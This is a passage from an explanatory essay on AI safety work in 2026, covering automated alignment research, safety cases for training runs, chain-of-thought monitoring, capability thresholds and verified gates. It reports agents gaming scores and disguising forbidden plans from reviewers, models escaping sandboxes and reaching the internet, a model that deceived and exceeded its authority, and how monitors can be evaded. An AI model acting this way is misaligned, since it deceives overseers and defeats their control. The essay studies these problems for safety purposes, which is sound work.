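The Petri results are the strongest of these because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. The methods reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. Chen and colleagues also did separate runs on sycophancy to find out which parts of their system mattered. In those runs, the complete system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, they collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

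The comparison favored the agents. The people submitted an idea once and never saw how it scored, while the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts. The best of those scores was also partly due to luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average to beat the human ideas.

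Chen and colleagues take the result to support a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. This is attractive on cost, since running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost about $960 in model use, excluding the processors for training. Eight hours of one person's work cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. The 30 runs that started from a human idea showed no clear difference from the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

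In an early experiment that came closer to building a successor, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and raised the unfinished model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

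In this experiment, however, Petri both guided the search and supplied the final score, whereas the earlier runs had kept it as an independent test. A solution fitted to Petri in particular would therefore have looked just as good. Chen and colleagues did reject solutions that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, which removes one way of fitting to Petri. They caution that the result covers only the ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

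### Who checks the method

An automated researcher judged by a score has an incentive to raise that score without improving its work, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 did with its detector. Chen and colleagues kept the evaluator out of the agents' reach. Each agent submitted a trained model and never saw the test questions. After a monitor scanned all 1,601 attempts, Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method for another chance at a higher score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

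The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors caught. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the researchers, checked their code before training and reviewed the suspicious cases afterwards, so a trick that one copy failed to recognise might also get past the others. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring or choose which runs to report.

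Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next. If the agents found no solution, people would at least know that they had failed. It would be worse if the agents produced convincing research with errors that neither people nor agents noticed, because people would then wrongly believe that the next system was safe. Bowkis and colleagues expect this even without sabotage, because alignment research includes vague tasks whose results are hard to judge.

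Chen and colleagues answer that they judge their methods by benchmarks chosen in advance, not by anyone's impression of the research. This is an advantage for the ten failures, which people already know how to measure. But someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks cover what matters and whether a good enough score justifies using the model, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgment. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

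The short papers let a person read what a method does before relying on it, and notice when the agents favor the same approach. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier research. If that approach had a hidden flaw, almost every candidate would share it, and choosing the highest-scoring one would not remove it.

Failures without a benchmark are a harder problem because agents have no score to improve. These failures may be new, or too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Failures that appear only after days of work are also slow to test for, so Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capabilities. They propose training a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict which new ones the next generation will have. The training examples could include only failures that somebody had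 eventually noticed.

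## OpenAI in 2026: safety cases for training runs

Anthropic's Risk Report covered models that already existed. In 2026, OpenAI also had to decide whether to let a training run continue when the run itself might be dangerous. In August, it put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (RL) on hold. In RL, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" and did smaller runs and tests in the meantime. In September, OpenAI proposed that developers work towards presenting such evidence in a safety case.

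### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is facts such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Engineers also look for defeaters, doubts that would invalidate the argument if correct.

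Suppose a company wants to train a coding agent with RL for a month. Part of its safety case might look like this:

- Claim: The agent will not get out of the training cluster unnoticed.
- Argument: To do so, it would have to break through a network barrier and also get past a monitor.
- Evidence: Testers tried to break through the barrier 300 times and always failed. The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged escapes.
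- Defeaters: The agent may become better at breaking out than the testers were. Real escapes may be harder to spot than staged ones. An agent clever enough to beat the barrier may also be able to fool the monitor.

By the 3/*N* rule, the 300 failed attempts put an upper limit of about 1% on the chance that an attempt gets through. If the monitor misses one escape in 20, however the agent got out, the limit for an unnoticed escape is about 0.05%. But if any agent that can beat the barrier can also fool the monitor, the limit is still 1%. Test results alone are not yet a safety case, because the same results give limits that differ twentyfold depending on what the argument assumes about the monitor.

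### How engineers use safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. It cites evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that connects each safety goal to its supporting evidence.

The work starts with a list of hazards. Engineers remove the ones they can, make the others less likely or less harmful, and log what they did about each. Some risk always remains (a nuclear plant can't completely rule out a radioactive spill), so a "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The British standard is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to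 the gain.

Lee and colleagues explain why this suits aircraft and reactors. Engineers build them to precise specifications, the same inputs produce the same outputs, and people understand how the components behave. An engineer can therefore start from a disaster, such as a loss of steering, and work backwards through every combination of component failures that could cause it. The finished case mostly stays valid until the design changes or the next certification is due.

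Tests are only one part of a safety case. Aerospace companies test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash.

### Where AI companies' versions fall short

In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They cited nuclear power and aviation as precedents. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies.

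Feakins and colleagues object that this line of work uses the term "safety case" but leaves out most of the method. In a typical AI safety case, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. In the engineering tradition, they would start the case before training and continue it until they retired the model. The case might record how they changed the training data to limit knowledge of biological weapons, or why they accepted a design whose reasoning is harder to read. If AI developers leave these practices out, the record of safety cases in aviation is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

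They also criticise particular arguments. One published template claims that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and cites evidence without explaining how it supports the claim. Another framework counts only harms on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, which leaves it unclear when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard. They worry more broadly about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company already planned to do.

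They are convincing about timing, but starting earlier would not solve everything. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, so a list of hazards drawn up beforehand will leave out unexpected abilities. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, and they note that frontier AI still lacks the industry standards from which other engineers derive their safety requirements. RL adds a further problem because it changes the model at every training step, whereas an aircraft's design stays fixed between approved changes.

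### What OpenAI proposed in September

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The company was still working on a framework, so the paper described an aim and some first steps, not a standard that OpenAI's own runs already met.

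Two containment failures prompted the proposal. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers should not rely only on sandboxing, which isolates a model from other computers. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a misconfigured part of the network and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

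The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three kinds of safeguard in the September guidelines. For each kind, the last column of the table adds a doubt that a safety case would have to answer.

| Safeguard | What developers should do | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Clean up tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track how often the model recognises a test | The model may behave well only when it recognises a test |
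| Containment | Use versions of the model from the run itself to attack the sandbox and every service it could reach | A later version may find a way out that earlier ones missed |
| Monitoring | Watch for misaligned actions live, alert someone on call, and pause the run automatically | The monitor may miss plans that the model does not write down |

Containment shows how the three depend on each other. The best way to find out whether a model can escape is to let it try, but it might succeed. OpenAI therefore wants a safety analysis before any such test, and that analysis has to rely on monitoring and on what people know about the model's alignment. Bukatin made a similar point about testing any candidate more capable than its predecessors.

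Several senior leaders, such as a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that each of them should be able to veto the run. The research leaders in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. Giving more people a veto can only make approval stricter, but it helps less if they all read the same document and rely on the same tests, because they are then likely to miss the same flaw. They would also all work for the developer, whereas METR's review of Anthropic, though redacted, involved people from outside the company.

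One of the guidelines covers models that help build other models. Developers should be able to trace every use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including any training data it generated and answers it graded, so they can undo the effects. Without records of these uses, a developer could shut down the misaligned model and still pass its behavior on to the next one.

The guidelines cover only RL, not the pretraining that comes before it, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki writes that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in pretraining, and that later training draws them out. A safety case that begins with RL therefore starts after the stage that Pachocki considers most important for new capabilities. Feakins and colleagues had warned against dividing up the development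 process in this way.

### Reviews from training to release

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next of three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use it for their work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside OpenAI can use it.

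The argument for safety has to change after training. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Afterward, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so isolation no longer provides much of the protection. The safety case then depends more on alignment, which is harder to demonstrate than a working firewall. A review that was thorough enough for one stage is therefore not necessarily enough for the next.

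The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes who makes such decisions. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The November account also mentions the advisory group and the committee, but only as bodies that "may" be involved in the stage reviews.

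OpenAI has also become faster at stopping a model. A system it calls the Control Room can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Deciding to give that order can take much longer. Under the rules that Help Net Security described in August, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arose. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm, so a model could keep acting for about an hour. The September guidelines would shorten this in some cases by pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

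### A successor that OpenAI turned down

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, but decided not to because the new model did worse than the old one on deception and on staying within the task people had authorised. The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on 28 September, the day OpenAI published its guidelines. In November, OpenAI cited the model as one it was holding back to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

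This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company's gate rejecting a candidate model for safety reasons. A gate that tested only capability would probably have passed the model, since a successor usually scores higher on most capability measures.

The tests could show that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people or exceeded its authority more often than GPT-6 Astra in the situations that OpenAI tried. A bad result is usually more informative than a good one, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. A bad score can also mislead, since a model might misbehave because it thinks a scenario is fictional. But mistakenly rejecting a safe model only delays a release, while accepting a dangerous one could do lasting harm.

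The tests could not show how often either model would deceive people in ordinary use, where the tasks are different and much more varied. They also could not show that GPT-6 Astra, the baseline, was safe, because a model can perform better than its successor and still be unsafe.

Comparing two finished models also can't show what went wrong. OpenAI planned to reuse the base model, which is the network after pretraining, and train it again. That makes sense if the later training caused the problem. If the problem came from pretraining, the next version might share it, or learn to show it less often in tests. OpenAI could check by training several versions from the same base model with different methods. If all of them had the same problem, the base model would be the likely cause.

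Repeated attempts also make a pass less convincing. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch a flawed model 90% of the time, and OpenAI trains five flawed versions. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. OpenAI could limit this risk with an error budget like the Statistical Gödel Machine's, but only for behaviour it knows how to measure, and only if it counted the failed versions as well as the one it released.

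### Reading what a model writes while it works

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read these steps. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a program might write, "The tests only check the output file, so I'll write the expected answer there." The output file might look normal, but the chain of thought shows that the agent cheated.

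OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. An agent that cheats without writing down its plan is less monitorable than one that writes it down, because the monitor has to infer its intention from its actions, and many harmful actions look ordinary on their own.

Training can easily destroy this source of evidence. If the program that grades the agent also reads its reasoning and lowers the grade for the sentence about the output file, the agent can improve its grade either by not cheating or by not writing that it cheats. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114. The September guidelines therefore say that automatic graders should not see a model's reasoning. This removes a direct incentive to hide plans, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will write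 down everything that influences its actions.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that the company's models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, but gives no figures. In his essay a week earlier, Pachocki wrote that he expected the main methods of checking alignment to get even worse, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them.

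A weaker monitor makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that cheats in some serious way, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor catches 95% of these models, a run without any alerts has about a 0.6% chance of having produced one. If the monitor catches only half, the same alert-free log leaves a chance of about 5%.

Developers can estimate what share of bad behaviour a monitor catches by staging examples and counting how many it flags. But a capable model might hide bad behaviour in ways the developers have not thought to stage, and the estimate would then be too high.

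### Thresholds tied to monitoring

Pachocki worries that AI will soon speed up research on pretraining. He describes how OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems in mathematics, and thinks a similar run of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He attributes the steep progress of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. He doubts that research on alignment and monitoring will move fast enough to make it acceptable to speed up AI research as much as possible.

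He therefore proposes that developers agree on a limit to their models' capabilities until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. The 30 November proposal by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman builds on this. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on monitorability. In a post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman named monitorability and alignment as the immediate limits on progress.

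To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. OpenAI reports its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, *p*₂ is the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Lower scores are better. The table shows Pachocki's figures, and the third column is calculated from them, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

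| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What appeared at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Small changes in the score have accompanied large changes in ability, but nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Developers could therefore use a perplexity threshold to decide when to take more care, but they couldn't use it to predict which abilities to guard against.

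Perplexity also misses much of the progress that matters. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Models might not have reached a limit set just below GPT-4's score in that time, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. If the limit were based on perplexity alone, a company close to it could put more effort into RL instead.

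Comparing different companies' models is harder still, because the models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the problem of comparison and that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score does not prove accuracy. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity produced the shape of its graph. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible.

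Outsiders can't settle such questions, because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that third parties cannot verify the figures. Pachocki chose this code because OpenAI relies on these numbers most when it judges its own progress. An advantage of private code is that other developers probably haven't trained on it. But only OpenAI can check whether its own models saw the test material, or something very similar, during training.

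An independent body could keep a secret collection of text and score every company's base models on it, counting per character to reduce the effect of differences in how models split text into tokens. It would need access to models that companies guard closely. It would also have to check for cheating, because a company might make its model look worse to stay within a limit.

Checking the perplexity figures would show only when a developer had reached a threshold. To go beyond it, the developer would have to show that people could still monitor its models. In its proposal, OpenAI does not specify how well a monitor must work, who would test it, or how anyone would enforce the limits. OpenAI says that its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other companies were working to comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on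 superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives this disadvantage as a reason for common standards, since a company could then be cautious without falling behind its rivals.

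## Whether autonomy and opacity strengthen the case for guarantees

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would need better safeguards as their models became more capable and harder to monitor. By similar reasoning, any self-improving system's gate has to be more reliable if people check fewer of the system's changes and understand less of what they check.

### Fewer checks, and weaker ones

The argument has four steps:

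1. People can make up for an unreliable gate by reviewing changes after the system has adopted them and reversing the bad ones.
2. As a system becomes more autonomous, people review fewer of its changes.
3. As it becomes more opaque, they notice fewer of the faults in the changes they do review. Its past behaviour also tells them less, because they don't know what produced it.
4. To keep the system as safe as before, the gate must therefore let fewer bad changes through.

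Suppose a gate has accepted 1,000 updates, of which five (0.5%) are bad. People review a random sample of the updates and reverse those they recognise as bad. The table shows how many bad updates remain on average.

| Updates people review | Share of bad ones they recognise | Bad updates left |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 0.5 |
| All | 50% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 4.55 |
| 10% | 50% | 4.75 |

In the last case, the gate's error rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.05% to bring the number back to 0.5. By the 3/*N* rule, showing that the error rate is that low takes about 6,000 trials without a failure, instead of 600.

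With these numbers, autonomy matters more than opacity, because even good reviewers can't catch bad updates they never see. Choosing carefully which updates to review would help a little. If people could pick out a riskier tenth that contained half of the bad updates, and recognised half of those, 3.75 bad updates would remain instead of 4.75.

The first step holds only if people can undo the harm. Luo and colleagues point out that restoring a robot's old software doesn't repair an object the robot has damaged. Changes that could cause such harm need a strong gate even if people review every one afterwards, so autonomy adds less to the case for a guarantee for these changes.

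The second step leaves out automated review. Autonomy removes human checks, but other AI models can still check each update. Their checks help less if the models are copies of one model, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, because they may miss the same faults.

There is good evidence for the third step. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that AI models are grown, not designed. Developers therefore have to experiment to find out what a model can do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and that users got around its safeguards within a day.

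They also give the example of a self-driving car that has gone a million miles without help from its test driver. This is good evidence that the car rarely fails under similar conditions. If other drivers become more aggressive around it, the record may no longer apply. People could work out how the car would respond if they understood how it made decisions; otherwise, they would have to test it again. A self-improving system's record also comes partly from earlier versions, which may have worked differently.

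The argument shows only that the gate must be more reliable. In the example, a gate that happened to be wrong once in 2,000 times would be good enough, whether or not anyone had a guarantee. But people who can't count on catching mistakes later need to know the error rate in advance, and they can't learn it from a test score alone, so a guarantee becomes more valuable.

People want guarantees more when a system is opaque, but opacity also makes guarantees harder to obtain. Davis and Myreen could prove that Milawa's core was sound because it was a short program with exact rules, and nobody has a comparable description of how a large language model works internally. Statistical certificates don't require such a description, but they assume that the model behaves in use as it did in testing, and an opaque model might detect the test and behave differently.

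### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and his 16 co-authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose to get around this problem by checking what an AI system does instead of how it works inside. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
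- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose a large neural network controls the greenhouse heater from the earlier example. Each evening it proposes a heating schedule for the next day. The world model has equations for how the heater and the weather change the temperature, and allows for a range of possible weather. The specification requires that the chance of the temperature going below 5 or above 35 degrees stay below 0.1%. If the verifier can show that a schedule meets this requirement, the greenhouse uses it. Otherwise, a simple thermostat controls the heater.

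Nobody has to know how the network chose the schedule. The network could even rewrite itself every night, because its schedules would go through the same check the next day. This works only if the network can't change the three components and has no way to affect the world other than proposing schedules.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives some of their levels.

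| Component | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 4: formal logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
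| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a limit on the probability of failure that is certain to be high enough |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A fixed benchmark like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would reach only level 2, even if it tested safety. A strong component also can't make up for a weak one. With a level 1 world model, even a perfect proof would show only that the schedule is safe in a simulated greenhouse, which may not behave like the real one.

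Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want to monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong, and to have a trustworthy backup ready. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time. If the world model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong in any hour, a one-day schedule proved safe in the model has at least a 97.6% chance of staying safe, but that minimum falls to 49% for a 30-day schedule.

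They expect the approach to take less work with repeated use. People can reuse a good specification and verifier for each new AI system, whereas a thorough set of tests takes about as much work every time. This is an advantage for a system that changes thousands of times. The greenhouse would need a new world model only if someone changed the greenhouse, not if the network changed.

### Proofs that come with the code

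*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes removing opacity by using neural networks to discover algorithms, then turning those algorithms into ordinary code, accompanied by a proof that the code meets a specification. An AI system could write both the code and the proof, but secure hardware would run the code only if the proof passed a checker that the AI system had not written.

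This relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express most of mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of Python. People could accept a proof from an AI system they didn't trust, just as the greenhouse agent's verifier could accept one from an unreliable suggester.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that neural networks owe their power to how well they learn, so people could replace them with ordinary code once the learning is done. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a small example in which his group trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program from it, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. But addition has a short, exact definition, and nobody has one for a useful answer to a medical question. A network that gives such answers may also contain no compact program to extract.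 Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI able to turn all its own knowledge into code might have to be as capable as the systems they want to control.

They also claim that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a safety property can't be proved from the axioms, it fails in some situation consistent with them. They say a powerful enough adversary may well find that situation.

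However, that situation might never occur. If the greenhouse axioms don't specify how cold the nights can get, nobody can prove that the heater will keep the plants alive, even if the nights never get cold enough to kill them. In that case, the proof is missing because the axioms are incomplete, not because the greenhouse is unsafe. Even where a proof exists, it may be too long for anyone to find. Tegmark and Omohundro have a stronger point about adversaries, who can manipulate tests and other evidence but can't make a false claim provable from true axioms.

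A year later, Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, make the more modest claim that their approach may not be the only way to get quantitative guarantees. They recommend developing weaker methods alongside it. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) also favours using several methods. He likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

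### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Safety is easy to specify in the greenhouse example because it only requires keeping the temperature within a range. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because the harm depends on who receives the advice and what they do with it. If developers instead required that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, the verifier would have to find out what an opaque network believes, which is the problem Guaranteed Safe AI was supposed to avoid.

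Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety require a formal definition of the desired behaviour, so this problem is not unique to theirs. They expect AI to help people write and criticise specifications. They also exclude goals that a system can always pursue further, because a system that can fully satisfy its specification has less reason to exploit flaws in the wording. This should make Goodhart's law less of a problem, but a system that perfectly meets a badly written specification can still do harm.

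In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This could rule out certain bugs in the code, but not a faulty transistor or an unexpected gust of wind. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

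Dickson thinks the risks that worry people most are too complex to model. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal gives the example of an AI system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below some limit. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers in this area simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The human body has about 36 trillion cells, and measuring their starting state would also be a huge task.

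A reader commenting on Dickson's post replies that people can prove narrower things. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it cannot make certain listed pathogens, and that proof wouldn't require simulating bodies. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this, and it would be useful. But they also propose a much broader check on any sequence, and the reader's reply doesn't answer the objection to that. A synthesiser limited only by a list could still make a dangerous virus that nobody had thought to include.

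Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model can be uncertain and still support a guarantee. For instance, it could allow for every way a person might plausibly behave instead of predicting what they will do. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to prove. If the model allows for too much, almost no useful action will be provably safe, and a gate that requires such proof will reject nearly everything.

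They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This does not follow, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. Their best reply is that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so other people can criticise them.

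*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a safety proof might become irrelevant whenever physicists revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They accept that physics alone is not enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

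Dickson's last objection is that even if a proof about a machine is correct, a buyer can't easily tell whether their machine is the one the proof describes. Checking is nearly impossible for a chatbot that people reach over the internet. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tamper-proof hardware, but someone would still have to inspect how companies made and installed it.

### Safeguarded AI after its change of plan

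The objection that proofs are too laborious has become less serious. Dickson himself thinks AI will help find proofs, and the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since changed a research programme because it expects this to happen soon.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple. According to the *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, its original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers" that people can verify. The *Safeguarded AI* page describes a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit that would develop the necessary machine learning.

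In November 2025, ARIA stopped its search for a recipient shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that the programme's leaders now expected frontier AI companies to develop many of the capabilities anyway, and thought they probably would not have found a suitable team.

In 2026, the programme is putting more work into its software tools, which it intends to make openly available. ARIA has also made cybersecurity the main focus of the programme's applications. The change makes sense if AI can now find proofs but people still struggle to model the world, because much of what people want to prove in cybersecurity is about software. It also suggests that the hardest part of the original plan, guaranteeing what AI does to people and physical systems, will take longer.

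### Verifying the gate and not the model

Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, tries to prove something much smaller. In Soni's Antahkarana system, a language model can propose any action, but a separate component decides whether to allow it. If the component allows the action, it issues a token that works once and only for that action. Parts that can affect anything outside the system will not act without a matching token.

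Soni wrote a simplified model of this mechanism and had a program check all 291 states the model can reach. No action happened without a token in any of them. To show that the program could find a fault, Soni also ran it on deliberately broken versions, and it found a way to bypass the gate in four steps. Other developers could easily copy this precaution. A similar test with a deliberately bad candidate would have exposed the bug in MedForge-RSI's gate, which accepted everything.

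Antahkarana can also change its own rules, such as how risky an action must look before the system notifies someone. It can adopt a stricter rule by itself if the rule passes a fixed series of tests, but a person must approve any looser one. This focuses people's attention on the changes most likely to make the system more permissive. The format for proposals can't refer to the tests, so the system can't propose to edit them. But stricter rules are not always safer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out, for example, that disabling the controller of a moving car is dangerous.

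A later version can improve its own abilities, but it adopts a change only if the change produces more answers that an outside check confirms as correct. In one run, a small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, and this test rejected a candidate that was more confident but no more accurate.

The proof does not cover the component's judgment about which actions are too risky. That judgment depends partly on a learned score, which the 291-state model leaves out. If the score rates a harmful action as harmless, the component will issue a valid token and the action will go ahead. Opacity is then still a problem in the part that scores actions, rather than the part that proposes them. Soni acknowledges this and that all the results come from Soni's own tests.

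This kind of proof is feasible now because the gate, unlike the model behind it, is small and designed. The proof can establish that nothing bypasses the gate, an assumption the Statistical Gödel Machine has to make about its protected evaluator. The two approaches could work together, with a proof that the system can't bypass the test and a statistical limit on how often the test is wrong.

### What a person in the loop can judge

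Developers could also limit autonomy and have people approve each important change. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that this control would stay meaningful. He compares the people approving changes to a judge deciding bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues its successor is safe.

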